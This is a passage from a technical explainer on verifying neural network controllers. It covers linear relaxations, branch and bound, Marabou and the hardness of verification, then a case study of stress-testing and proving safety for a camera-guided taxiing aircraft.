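Switches make the problem hard. If z may take any value between 0 and 1, what remains is an ordinary linear problem that solvers can handle quickly. Adding the two upper limits on a in the example then gives

2a ≤ 0.2z + (p − q) + 0.2 × (1 − z) = (p − q) + 0.2

The switch disappears and leaves a ≤ (p − q)/2 + 0.1. This is the triangle relaxation that Ehlers used. In general, for a neuron with input v between l < 0 and u > 0, it replaces a = max(0, v) by

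a ≥ 0, a ≥ v, and a ≤ u × (v − l) / (u − l)

On a graph of a against v, the first two limits follow the ReLU's bent line from below, and the third is the straight line joining its two ends. The three lines enclose a triangle, and the verifier treats any point in it as possible, although the true values lie only on the bent line.

Linear bound propagation starts with the output and substitutes such lines layer by layer until only the pixels are left. In the example, this takes one step:

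y = a + b ≤ (p − q)/2 + 0.1 + (p + q − 0.5) = 1.5p + 0.5q − 0.4

Both pixels have positive weights, so the highest value is at p = q = 0.6, which gives y ≤ 0.8. This bound is tighter than the 0.9 from interval arithmetic, because the −q from the first neuron partly cancels the +q from the second, but it is still not enough to prove the property. At p = q = 0.6 the relaxation allows a = 0.1, while the real network gives a = 0 and y = 0.7, so this image is not a counterexample.

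The next table compares the methods for several budgets. The output must stay below 0.75.

| Budget δ | Interval bound | Triangle bound | True highest output | What settles the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | intervals prove the property |
| 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.66 | the triangle proves it |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | a split proves it |
| 0.15 | 1.10 | 0.95 | 0.80 | a counterexample refutes it |

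The triangle method is sound because it never leaves out a possible output, but it is incomplete because it cannot prove the property at a budget of 0.10. In a deep network, loose bounds in one layer also loosen those in the next. But the bounds take little computation, and they work for other types of network unit. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) uses straight lines to bound smooth functions from above and below, including functions such as Mish that have no separate on and off cases.

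### Branch and bound

Branch and bound keeps a list of cases and a quick bound for each one. It discards a case if the bound proves the property there, and otherwise splits it into smaller cases. It also runs the network on images that seem likely to violate the property, because finding a violation ends the search immediately.

For the example with a budget of 0.1, the triangle gives an upper bound of 0.8, and running the network on p = q = 0.6 gives 0.7. The highest output is therefore between 0.7 and 0.8, a range that includes the threshold of 0.75. After splitting the unstable neuron, both cases have an upper bound of 0.7, which equals the value already found, so the search ends.

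*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) showed that Reluplex and Ehlers's verifier are both versions of this scheme, with different bounds and different ways of choosing the next split. Reluplex replaces the triangle's sloping upper limit with a flat one, a ≤ u, which gives 0.9 instead of 0.8 in the example. Bunel and colleagues combined parts of existing methods to make verification almost 100 times faster in some cases.

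A verifier can also split the input box instead of a neuron. Halving the range of p in the example gives a bound of about 0.63 for the darker half, which is enough to verify that half, and about 0.77 for the brighter half, which needs further splitting. Splitting the input box works well for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs. With 128 pixels, halving every range once would produce 2¹²⁸ boxes, so splitting neurons is usually better for images.

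*Beta-CROWN* (2021) reduced the computation needed for neuron splits by including them in linear bound propagation instead of calling a separate linear solver for each case. In the off case of the example, q − p is never negative, so adding β × (q − p) to the formula for y, for any β ≥ 0, still gives a valid upper bound. The program chooses the β that makes the bound lowest. Here the best β is 0, because the off case is already settled. The method is complete if the program runs to the end, and its bounds are still valid if it stops early. The verifier that won the 2026 competition builds on this method and runs much of the calculation on graphics processors, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

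### Marabou, the successor to Reluplex

Marabou began as a rewrite of Reluplex and now combines most of these techniques. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that can read a network file and accept a query in a few lines of Python. In the example, the user would limit p and q to between 0.4 and 0.6, require the output to be at least 0.75 and call the solver. Marabou would report that no solution exists. With limits of 0.35 and 0.65, it would return two pixel values that satisfy the query.

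By default, Marabou now adds up how far all the ReLUs are from their correct outputs and tries to reduce the total to zero, instead of repairing them one at a time. In the example with a budget of 0.1, the total cannot fall below 0.05, because y reaches 0.75 only if a is at least 0.05 too large. With a budget of 0.15, the total can reach zero, which gives a counterexample. If the total does not reach zero, Marabou splits the neuron that it estimates affects the total most, then recalculates the linear bounds for each new case.

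The verifier can also divide one query among several processors. By default, it splits the input ranges if there are ten or fewer inputs, and the neurons otherwise. Researchers have used it on controllers that act repeatedly, for example to check whether a robot can return to the same state within a given number of steps and so could drive in circles forever.

### Why the general problem is hard

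Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that a yes answer can be checked quickly given the right hint, and that a fast method for all such networks would also lead to a fast method for every other problem whose yes answers can be checked this way. Nobody knows of such a method, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

Katz and colleagues argued for this by turning a logic puzzle into a network. In the puzzle, known as 3-SAT, each clause names three conditions, such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to make all the clauses true at once. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, one ReLU can check a clause with conditions c₁, c₂ and c₃:

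clause = 1 − max(0, 1 − c₁ − c₂ − c₃)

The result for each clause is 1 if at least one of its conditions is true and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the results for all n clauses, and the verifier checks whether the sum can reach n. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

Sälzer and Lange (*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, 2022) found gaps in the original proof. One concerned inputs other than exactly 0 or 1. Another was that the proposed hint, a suitable input, might have needed too many digits to check quickly. They repaired the proof by using the list of which ReLUs are on as the hint instead, which leaves only a linear problem to solve. They also showed that verification is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

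However, NP-completeness describes the worst case over all networks, so a particular network may still be easy to verify. Sälzer and Lange showed that if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, the time grows only polynomially with the rest of the problem, including the number of pixels. That limit may still allow a huge number of cases. The aircraft's 32 ReLUs allow at most 2³², or about 4.3 billion, but good bounds can eliminate most of them.

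The difficulty in practice depends largely on how many neurons are unstable, which depends on both the network and the perturbation budget. For one ACAS Xu input, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove robustness when each input value could change by up to 0.01, 221 seconds for 0.025, and 14,560 seconds (about four hours) for 0.1. Another input took only 863 seconds at 0.1.

Tjeng and colleagues verified some networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs because they could show that most neurons were always on or always off within the box. For one handwritten-digit classifier and a budget of 0.1, they found a harmful perturbation for 4.38% of the test images and proved that none existed for the rest. Many other large networks still cannot be verified, so the number of ReLUs alone does not reliably predict whether a proof is possible.

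The theorem also does not rule out fast methods that sometimes leave the question undecided. An incomplete verifier can be fast on every network because it may stop without an answer, and a search for failures may find a counterexample quickly even when a proof would take years.

### From yes or no to the largest output change

A robustness query specifies an output change ε that counts as too large. For a vehicle, the largest output change possible within the perturbation budget is often more useful. A verifier can find it by repeating the yes-or-no query with different values of ε, halving the remaining range each time.

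In the example with a budget of 0.1, the triangle bound shows that the output can rise by at most 0.3 from its clean value of 0.5.

| Can the output rise by at least … ? | Answer | Remaining range for the largest rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.150 | yes | 0.150 to 0.300 |
| 0.225 | no | 0.150 to 0.225 |
| 0.1875 | yes | 0.1875 to 0.225 |
| 0.20625 | no | 0.1875 to 0.20625 |

The true value is 0.2, and nine questions would narrow it down to a range less than a thousandth wide. A yes answer can save steps, because it includes an image whose output may be well above the value asked about. If the first counterexample had p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, it would immediately raise the lower end of the range to 0.2. The same search downwards finds the largest fall, which here is also 0.2.

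If a query times out, the earlier answers still give a valid range, though a wider one. The queries can also run in parallel on different processors, as in the experiments on taxiway images. Alternatively, branch and bound can search for the highest output directly until its upper and lower bounds meet.

Katz and colleagues pointed out that the same halving could also find the largest safe budget once a wrong output is defined. They instead tested five preset budgets on each of five ACAS Xu inputs, and for one input the results put the largest safe budget between 0.025 and 0.05. In the two-pixel example, the estimate stays below 0.75 for any budget under 0.125.

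### What a tester can do with a counterexample

A counterexample is a specific input, so a tester can check it by running the network once. Rounding can still cause disputes when the output is very close to the threshold. The image p = 0.625, q = 0.375 gives an output of exactly 0.75, and doing the arithmetic in a different order could put the result just below that. In the 2026 competition, according to Ladner and colleagues, the input had to meet its limits exactly, but the output could miss the threshold by up to 0.0001. A counterexample that needed this tolerance still earned full points, but it did not count as evidence against another program's proof.

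A proof is harder to check. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their safeguards did not guarantee soundness. Marabou can produce a certificate that a separate program checks. For the off case in the example, the certificate would only need to add the limits p ≤ 0.6 and q ≤ 0.6. The sum gives y ≤ 0.7, which contradicts y ≥ 0.75. For the on case, doubling p ≤ 0.6 is enough. As of 2024, Marabou could not produce certificates when using some of its features, including its parallel mode.

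A counterexample can reveal a fault in the network or in the property. Reluplex found an input, with "weak left" as the previous advice, for which an ACAS Xu network disagreed with the original lookup table. Simulations had also shown the disagreement, and the plan was to retrain the network. Another property was too strict. It required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst option when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed for 35 networks, but the developers accepted this because the networks strongly tended to repeat their previous advice.

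Counterexamples can also serve as training data. Pei and colleagues retrained networks on the altered images that had caused errors and reduced the number of violations by up to 60.2%. But retraining changes the weights, so the verifier has to repeat every earlier proof.

A counterexample for a camera image gives the exact pixel values of one frame that causes a perception error. A tester can feed that frame into a closed-loop simulation to see how far the error moves the vehicle, then run the verifier on the next image.

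## An aircraft driven off its taxiway by search and verifier together

Julian and colleagues automated this alternation between verifier and simulation for the taxiing aircraft. For each simulated second, a search program picks a direction, and the verifier Marabou finds the small image change that pushes the steering furthest that way. A flight simulator then moves the aircraft and produces the next image. If the search succeeds, it produces a series of perturbed images, one per second, that leads the aircraft off the taxiway.

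### Searching for the most likely failure

The search program uses adaptive stress testing (AST). In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, to find the most likely ways for aircraft to come dangerously close to each other despite the system's advice.

AST looks for likely failures because some failure, such as a collision with a car that swerves at the last moment, is almost always possible. The method therefore needs a model of how probable each disturbance is. If the disturbances a₀, a₁ and so on are independent of each other, the probability of a whole series is

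p(a₀) × p(a₁) × … × p(aₜ₋₁)

AST looks for the series that ends in a failure and makes this product as large as possible. It treats the simulator as a black box and needs only four functions from it:

- Initialize loads a chosen state, such as the aircraft's position and heading.
- Step applies one disturbance and advances the simulation by one time step.
- IsTerminal returns true if the run is over.
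- IsFailure returns true if the vehicle has failed.

The search itself is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from many trial runs which actions earn the highest total reward. The actions here are the disturbances, and the reward for each step is

- 0 if the vehicle has failed,
- log p(a) if the run continues,
- −α − β × (distance from failure) if the run ends without a failure.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the failure with the highest total reward is also the most probable one. The constants α and β are large. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) sets them to 10,000 and 1,000 in a toy problem about balancing a pole on a cart.

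Suppose the aircraft search used the same two values. A run of 40 undisturbed frames has a total log-probability of about −37, because each frame contributes −0.92 under the probability model that fits the study's results. A run that leaves the taxiway after 11 strongly perturbed frames totals −98. Without a penalty, the undisturbed run would score higher. But it ends on the centreline, 10 metres from failure, so the penalty subtracts 10,000 + 10 × 1,000 = 20,000, and the run that leaves the taxiway scores far higher.

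The distance term guides the search before it finds a failure, because a run that ends 2 metres from the edge is penalised less than one that ends in the middle. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, warn that without such guidance the program may learn to choose only likely disturbances and never find a failure.

### A tree of possible runs

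Even with two possible disturbances per frame, a run of 26 frames has 2²⁶, or about 67 million, possible series of disturbances. Monte Carlo tree search tries a small share of them, focusing mostly on the promising ones. It stores the runs as a tree. The root is the starting state, and each branch is a disturbance that leads to the resulting state.

For each state s in the tree, the program records N(s), the number of times it has visited s. For each disturbance a it has tried in s, it records N(s, a), the number of tries, and Q(s, a), the average total reward from that point on. It then repeats the following steps.

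1. Search: starting from the root, follow existing branches until it is time to try a new disturbance.
2. Expansion: simulate one step with the new disturbance and add the resulting state to the tree.
3. Rollout: continue the run with a simple default rule until it ends or reaches a set length, and add up the rewards.
4. Update: revise the counts and averages of all the branches on the path.

When it follows existing branches, the program picks the one with the highest value of

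Q(s, a) + c × √(log N(s) / N(s, a))

The second term favours disturbances that the program has rarely tried, and the constant c sets how strongly. Suppose c is 100 and the program has visited a state ten times. It pushed left eight times, with an average reward of −300, and right twice, with an average of −350. The formula gives −300 + 54 = −246 for left and −350 + 107 = −243 for right, so the program tries right again despite the lower average. If that run has a reward of −290, the average for right rises to −350 + 60/3 = −330.

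A separate rule limits how quickly the tree widens. The program adds a new disturbance at a state only if the number already tried there is below k × N(s)ʰ, where k and h are settings. With k = 1 and h = 0.5, the program would add a sixth disturbance only after 25 visits. This keeps the program from trying each disturbance only once, which would teach it little about any of them.

Rollouts take a lot of computation when every step needs a new image, so Julian and colleagues computed a set of rollouts in advance and estimated the value of new ones by interpolation.

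*Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* had already applied tree search to images in 2017, but it altered the features of one image at a time. In the aircraft search, each level of the tree is a new camera frame.

### From 128 pixel changes to one number

Tree search works well with a few options per step, but a perturbation of the aircraft's image has 128 pixel values. Even if each pixel could only darken, lighten or stay the same, there would be 3¹²⁸, or about 10⁶¹, options per frame.

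Julian and colleagues reduced these to a single signed number. If the search picks +0.035, Marabou looks for the perturbation x̃ that solves

maximise f(x + x̃) − f(x), subject to ‖x̃‖∞ ≤ 0.035

where f(x) is the rudder command for image x. If the search picks −0.035, Marabou lowers the rudder command as far as it can within the same budget. The formula that turns the estimated position and heading into a rudder command is linear, so the researchers merged it into the network's last layer. Marabou could then work on the rudder command directly.

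This reduction loses less than it might seem to. The image affects the aircraft's motion only through the rudder command, so two perturbations that produce the same command have the same effect on the run. The probability model also depends only on the size of the budget:

p(a) = normal density at δ, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

The most probable perturbation that produces a given command is therefore the one with the smallest budget. Marabou's solutions meet this condition because they produce the largest change possible within each budget. However, the search has only a few fixed budgets, so it can't use a perturbation of intermediate strength.

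### Ten queries at a time

Marabou decides one yes-or-no query at a time by bounding and splitting ReLU cases. To find the largest change in the rudder command, Julian and colleagues ran ten queries in parallel with evenly spaced values of ε, then repeated this within the remaining range until it was no wider than 0.003.

The following example assumes that Marabou has already ruled out a change of 0.110 or more.

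| Round | Values of ε tested | Largest "yes" | Smallest "no" | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010, 0.020, … 0.100 | 0.060 | 0.070 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.0609, 0.0618, … 0.0691 | 0.0636 | 0.0645 | 0.0009 |

The parallel version needs two rounds, whereas halving the range one query at a time would take six. It uses 20 queries instead of six, so it saves time only if the computer can run each round's queries at the same time. Each round also lasts as long as its slowest query.

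The search returns the perturbation from the last "yes", which changes the rudder command by at least 0.0636. The aircraft's control formula adds 0.015 to the command for each metre of sideways position, so this perturbation has the same effect as a 4.2-metre error in the position estimate. The tolerance of 0.003 corresponds to 20 centimetres.

*Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (2020) criticises repeated queries of this kind because they take a lot of computation, much of it repeated. It describes an extension of Marabou that searches for the largest change directly.

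### The aircraft and its network

The simulated aircraft was a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan in X-Plane 11, a flight simulator with realistic images. It taxied at 5 metres per second at Grant County International Airport. The software shrank each camera image to 8 by 16 grey pixels, then shifted the pixel values to average 0.5. This shift made the network less sensitive to changes in overall brightness.

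Julian and colleagues designed the network to use as few ReLUs as possible, partly so that Marabou could verify it quickly. Eight filters, each 8 by 8 pixels, cover the left half of the image and then the right half, which takes 16 ReLUs. Two more layers have eight ReLUs each, for a total of 32.

The controller worked well on unaltered images. In 400 test runs under four cloud conditions, the aircraft started up to 5 metres from the centreline and up to 20° off course. After 20 seconds, it was 0.29 metres from the centreline on average and never more than 1.02 metres away. Its heading was within 2° of the correct one in every run.

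In the stress tests, a run counted as a failure if the aircraft strayed more than 10 metres from the centreline. Otherwise, the run ended once the aircraft had travelled 200 metres along the taxiway, which takes 40 seconds in a straight line and longer if it weaves.

### Results of the search

The search chose each frame's disturbance from a set of two to six values, evenly spaced from −δ to +δ. With two values, every frame received either −δ or +δ. With three, the search could also leave a frame unchanged. The next table gives the results of the tree search, which always started near the centreline.

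| Disturbances to choose from | Largest budget δ | Frames until failure | Average budget used | Reported log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.020 | no failure found | – | – |
| 2 | 0.027 | no failure found | – | – |
| 2 | 0.028 | 26 | 0.028 | −125.8 |
| 2 | 0.029 | 24 | 0.029 | −123.0 |
| 2 | 0.035 | 21 | 0.035 | −147.9 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 11 | 0.040 | −98.1 |
| 3 | 0.035 | 35 | 0.030 | −215.9 |
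| 4 | 0.035 | 35 | 0.031 | −213.9 |
| 6 | 0.035 | 46 | 0.028 | −249.5 |

A controller that passed 400 ordinary tests failed after 26 seconds of very small changes to its camera images. The budget for these changes was 0.028, or about seven of the 256 grey levels. With a budget of 0.02, the aircraft never went more than 5 metres from the centreline.

Julian and colleagues also tried deep Q-learning, which trains a second neural network to predict the value of each disturbance in any state. Because this network generalizes to similar states, it can be used to attack the aircraft wherever it starts, while the tree search would have to be rerun for each starting position.

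| Disturbances to choose from | Largest budget δ | Frames until failure | Average budget used | Reported log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.035 | 28 | 0.035 | −197.2 |
| 4 | 0.035 | 39 | 0.033 | −252.9 |
| 6 | 0.035 | 27 | 0.032 | −166.7 |

Deep Q-learning did worse than tree search with two or four disturbances and better with six. It took 24 to 36 hours, compared with 1 to 6 hours for tree search. By contrast, *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that in a simulation of a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, deep reinforcement learning was more efficient than tree search and found failures that were more likely to occur.

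To measure Marabou's contribution, Julian and colleagues replaced it with random sampling. For each frame, they drew 5,000 random perturbations, which took about as long as Marabou did, and used the one that changed the output most. With a budget of 0.035, the aircraft never went more than 5 metres from the centreline.

A rough calculation explains why. If all 128 pixels matter equally and no ReLU switches, the best of 5,000 random perturbations changes the network's output by only a fifth to a third of the maximum possible, depending on how the perturbations are drawn. Random sampling with a budget of 0.035 is therefore about as strong as Marabou with a budget of 0.007 to 0.011, far below the 0.028 at which Marabou's perturbations first caused a failure.

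The experiment omits a more demanding comparison with a gradient attack such as projected gradient descent, which also finds strong perturbations. On a network with 32 ReLUs, such an attack might find perturbations nearly as strong as Marabou's in a fraction of the time, and any resulting failure would be just as valid because the simulator would confirm it. Unlike a gradient attack, Marabou also proves that no perturbation within the budget changes a given frame's rudder command by much more than the one it finds, but the closed-loop results don't depend on that proof.

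### Swinging like a pendulum

With a budget of 0.040, the search pushed the aircraft left in every frame until it ran off the taxiway. With 0.035, a constant push was not enough, because as the aircraft drifts left, the network's estimate changes and the controller steers back to the right until the correction balances the perturbation.

The search got around this by first turning the aircraft to the right and then pushing it hard to the left, so that it crossed the centreline at an angle and ran off the left side. When the search could choose from six disturbances, the aircraft swung back and forth across the centreline before it left the taxiway.

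Swinging the aircraft from one side to the other can carry it further than a constant push. Suppose a constant push would eventually hold the aircraft 8 metres to the left, and that the aircraft overshoots each new resting position by 20% of the distance it has to travel. From the centreline, it overshoots by 1.6 metres and reaches 9.6, so it stays on the taxiway. If the perturbation first holds it 8 metres to the right and then reverses, the aircraft has to travel 16 metres. It then overshoots by 3.2 metres, reaches 11.2 and leaves the taxiway.

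A constant push therefore needs a budget between 0.035 and 0.040 to cause a failure, but the search caused one with 0.028 by changing the direction of the push. Testing only the largest constant error would have overestimated how much perturbation the aircraft can tolerate.

### Gaps between the centreline dashes

Julian and colleagues examined the images from the 21-frame failure. In seconds 14 and 15, the aircraft crossed the centreline through a gap between two painted dashes. The perturbations Marabou found could change the rudder command much more in the frames from those two seconds than in earlier ones.

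Repeating the attack from different starting points along the taxiway tested whether the gap mattered. The aircraft reached the edge when it crossed the centreline between dashes and stayed on the taxiway when it did not. This is good evidence of a weakness at the gaps, and engineers can add images of them to the training data.

They also reconstructed full-size taxiway images that would shrink to the perturbed ones. In these, the taxiway's edge lines were so dark that they were hard to see, which suggests that the network relies on them. This evidence is weaker because many different full-size images shrink to the same 128 pixels. The researchers made theirs by adjusting the brightness of the original image, and another method could have produced a different picture.

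*Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* found another weak point at this airport besides the gap. With unaltered images and a different network, the aircraft was less safe to the right of the centreline than to the left. The camera is on the right wing, so it captures less of the runway when the aircraft is on the right. Julian and colleagues had suggested adding a camera on the left wing, and this result supports the idea, although neither study tested it.

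### How likely is the most likely failure?

The reported log-likelihoods make the 11-frame failure look like the most probable one. That ranking depends on a detail of the calculation, as some arithmetic that is not in the study shows. The reported values for two disturbances all match a standard normal density at δ/0.01. For a budget of 0.028, the logarithm of that density is

−0.919 − 2.8²/2 = −4.839

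and 26 frames give 26 × (−4.839) = −125.8, as reported. The study's formula, however, defines p(a) as the density of δ itself. With a standard deviation of 0.01, that density is 100 times as high, which adds log 100 = 4.605 to every frame. If all failures had the same number of frames, this constant would not affect the ranking, but they range from 11 to 26.

| Budget δ | Frames | As reported | With the density of δ itself | Compared with an undisturbed run |
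|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.028 | 26 | −125.8 | −6.1 | −101.9 |
| 0.029 | 24 | −123.0 | −12.5 | −100.9 |
| 0.035 | 21 | −147.9 | −51.2 | −128.6 |
| 0.040 | 11 | −98.1 | −47.5 | −88.0 |

With the density of δ itself, the 26-frame failure becomes much more likely than the 11-frame one. An undisturbed frame would also earn a positive reward of 3.69, so the search would gain by delaying the failure as long as possible. A density is not a probability, and its value depends on the unit of measurement, so measuring δ in grey levels would change all the totals again.

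The last column avoids this by comparing each failure with an undisturbed run of the same length. The constants then cancel, leaving −(δ/0.01)²/2 for each frame. This gives the reported order, so the study's ranking is reasonable even though it doesn't follow from the formula as written.

If δ were random with a standard deviation of 0.01, the chance of 11 frames in a row with a disturbance of 0.040 or more in either direction would be about 10⁻⁴⁶. For 26 frames in a row of at least 0.028, it would be about 10⁻⁶⁰. The likelihood therefore helps steer the search towards brief and faint perturbations, but it does not estimate how often an aircraft would leave the taxiway.

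The model of noise is also unrealistic, because it makes a change of 0.028 to one pixel exactly as likely as the same change to all 128. If the pixels varied independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.01, the log-likelihood of a frame with every pixel changed by 0.028 would be −502 relative to a clean frame, instead of −3.9.

The search also appears to have missed the most likely failure under its own model. With three, four or six disturbances and a largest budget of 0.035, it could still choose +0.035 or −0.035 in every frame. The 21-frame failure, with a log-likelihood of −147.9, was therefore available if the runs started from the same state. The search instead returned failures with log-likelihoods between −213.9 and −249.5. The three-disturbance result is consistent with 30 full-strength frames and five undisturbed ones, which is more full-strength frames than the 21-frame failure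 used.

Julian and colleagues explain that having more disturbances to choose from makes failures harder to find, because the search also has to try many weak ones. Koren and colleagues say one limit of AST is that it can settle on a solution that is better than similar ones but may not be the best overall. They also point out that the likelihood of the most likely failure is an upper limit on the likelihood of every other failure. The search provides this limit only if it has found the most likely failure.

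### What the taxiing result does not cover

Julian and colleagues say the method is for systems in a black-box environment. The simulator is a black box, but Marabou needs all the network's weights, so Corso and colleagues describe the method as a white-box network analyser combined with tree search. A tester without the weights would have to replace Marabou, and the random sampling in this study was much too weak to do so.

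The perturbations apply to the shrunken image, in which each pixel is the average of 16 pixels from the larger one. If the noise in those 16 were independent, averaging would reduce it to about a quarter, so a standard deviation of 0.01 in the small image would correspond to about 0.04 in the larger one. An attacker at the camera would also need each change to survive the cropping, averaging and brightness correction. The study shows how sensitive the network is, but not how easily someone could exploit this on a real taxiway.

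Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that disturbances in successive frames are independent. But dirt stays on a lens and low sun lasts for minutes, so a single cause could push the aircraft the same way in 11 consecutive frames, which the model would treat as 11 independent events. However, a smudge keeps the same pattern from frame to frame, so it might have much less effect than the patterns Marabou computes separately for each image.

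The study leaves skid marks and puddles to future work. Other tests of similar tasks suggest that some natural changes do little harm. In tests of a taxiing network from Boeing, described in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), the team added an artificial tyre mark to the runway, then dropped it from the experiments because its effect was negligible. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) reports that the aircraft's own evening shadow on the runway did not significantly affect the controller.

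The search found no failure at a budget of 0.027, but this does not prove that the aircraft is safe at that budget, because the search tried only part of the tree, with two disturbances and one starting area. The weakness at the gaps shows how much the starting point matters, since the same attack succeeded or failed depending on where the aircraft crossed the centreline.

Marabou's tolerance may matter too. Raising the budget from 0.027 to 0.028 allows a perturbation about 4% stronger. If the largest change in the rudder command were 0.06, this would add about 0.002 to it, which is less than the tolerance of 0.003. The true threshold could therefore be somewhat lower than the table suggests.

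### From camera pixels to simulated rain

Kochenderfer and other colleagues later applied AST to road vehicles, using a more realistic model of disturbances. *How Do We Fail?* (Delecki, Itkina and colleagues, 2022) tested a system that detects other vehicles with lidar, tracks them and predicts where they will go. Tree search chose the intensity of simulated rain and the random numbers that determined which laser points the rain removed, shifted or reflected. Because these disturbances come from a physical model, their likelihoods are more meaningful than those based on a pixel budget.

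The experiments used 123 recorded driving scenes in clear weather, each 20 seconds long. A tracking failure occurred when the system lost a vehicle or misjudged its position by more than 2 metres. A prediction failure occurred when the system's five most confident predictions all ended more than 15 metres from the vehicle's true position.

| Simulated rain and type of failure | Scenes with a failure, AST | Scenes with a failure, random search |
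|---|---|---|
| 20 to 40 mm per hour, tracking or prediction | 51.2% | 25.1% |
| 5 to 15 mm per hour, tracking or prediction | 31.7% | 22.1% |
| 5 to 15 mm per hour, prediction only | 29.3% | 21.9% |

AST took about 90 minutes per scene, compared with 60 for random search, so a small part of AST's advantage may come from its longer running time. An attack that removed the most important laser points found failures in 69.1% of scenes, but it removed 8.1% of the points on the affected vehicle, compared with about 0.04% for AST in heavy rain.

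In another example, with one turning vehicle, AST left the first two frames unchanged and then removed 15 points. The system then estimated that the vehicle was facing almost the opposite way and predicted that it would drive in that direction. The attack on important points removed 112 points across all the frames and hid the vehicle completely.

Delecki and colleagues did not use a verifier, and they tested on recorded scenes rather than in a closed loop. If the system wrongly predicts that a neighbouring car will cut in, the recording continues as before, so the experiment cannot show whether the vehicle would have braked. Their study models disturbances better than the taxiing experiment does, but it shows less about the consequences.

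Neither study can prove that no failures exist. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* attempted to prove this for the taxiing aircraft by replacing the camera with a generative network.

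## The taxiing aircraft again, with a generative network in place of the camera

To prove that the aircraft stays on course, a verifier has to start from the set of all images the camera could produce. That set is hard to specify, because most combinations of grey values for the 128 pixels look nothing like a runway, and no formula picks out the ones that do. A range for the aircraft's position and heading is easy to state, such as up to 10 metres from the centreline and up to 10° off course.

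Sydney Katz, Anthony Corso, Christopher Strong and Mykel Kochenderfer proposed a way round this in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Sydney Katz is not the Katz behind Reluplex). They trained a second network to generate the image for a given position and heading, then verified the two networks as one. The generative network replaces the real camera throughout the proof.

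### A network that draws the runway

The surrogate comes from a conditional generative adversarial network, a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator takes the aircraft's position p, its heading error θ and two random numbers between −1 and 1, and outputs an image of 8 by 16 pixels. The discriminator takes an image and the corresponding state, and estimates the probability that the image is real. Training rewards the discriminator for distinguishing real images from generated ones, and the generator for producing images that the discriminator classifies as real.

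The generator takes the two random numbers, called latent variables, as inputs because position and heading don't fully determine the image. An aircraft 2 metres to the right of the centreline may be next to a painted dash or next to a gap. Nobody specifies what the numbers represent, so their effect on the image is learned during training.

The generator's output has the same format as the perception network's input, so the researchers could connect the two. The joined network takes four numbers and returns an estimate of the aircraft's position and heading. Splitting the input box works well because there are only four inputs.

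The training data were 10,000 simulated images from one 200-metre stretch of runway, with the aircraft up to 11 metres from the centreline and up to 30° off course. The first generator was a convolutional network that most verifiers could not handle, so the team trained a simpler network to reproduce its images. The simpler network has 1,024 ReLUs, in four hidden layers of 256, and the perception network has only 32, so most of the verifier's work goes into the generator.

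The team also tried training the plain generator directly against the discriminator, but it seemed to draw only views between the dashes. This is a common fault called mode collapse, in which a generator keeps producing the same few images because they fool the discriminator. A proof based on this generator would not have covered an aircraft passing a dash. Drawing only views of an aircraft passing a dash would have been worse, because the stress test had found the aircraft easiest to push off course in the gaps between dashes.

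### From one cell to the next

The controller in this study sets a steering angle φ, in degrees, from the estimated position in metres and heading in degrees:

φ = −0.74 p − 0.44 θ

The aircraft then moves according to

next p = p + v Δt sin θ

next θ = θ + (v / L) Δt tan φ

where v is the speed (5 metres per second), L the distance between the front and back wheels (5 metres) and Δt the time step. An aircraft 8 metres off the centreline and pointing straight ahead gets a steering angle of −5.9°, which turns it back towards the middle by about 5.9° in one second.

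The proof divides the ranges of position and heading into 128 parts each, giving 16,384 cells. If the grid spans the same range as the training images, each cell is 17 centimetres wide and 0.47° high. For each cell, the verifier finds the lowest and highest steering angles that the joined network can produce for any state in the cell and any permitted latent values. The program then calculates where the aircraft could be after one step. It combines the highest position with the highest heading, and the lowest with the lowest, so the calculated range may be too wide but never too narrow.

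Take a cell with positions from 4.00 to 4.17 metres and headings from −5.00° to −4.53°, and suppose the verifier bounds the steering angle between −2° and 1°. After a step of one second,

- the position is between 4.00 − 0.44 = 3.56 and 4.17 − 0.39 = 3.78 metres,
- the heading is between −5.00 − 2.00 = −7.00° and −4.53 + 1.00 = −3.53°.

This rectangle overlaps about 20 cells of the grid, and the program treats every state in all of them as possible.

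Once the program has listed the possible next cells for each cell, it no longer needs the networks. To check whether the aircraft can leave the runway, it works backwards from the cells beyond the runway's edges, which are 10 metres either side of the centreline. It marks those cells, then every cell that can lead to a marked one, and repeats this until it finds no more. An aircraft that starts in an unmarked cell stays on the runway. The result for a marked cell is inconclusive, because the route to the edge may exist only in the widened rectangles.

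To find out whether the aircraft ends up near the centreline, the program works forwards from all the cells that overlap the starting region, repeatedly replacing them with their next cells. If a step leaves the collection unchanged, all later steps will too, so a finite calculation covers an unlimited time.

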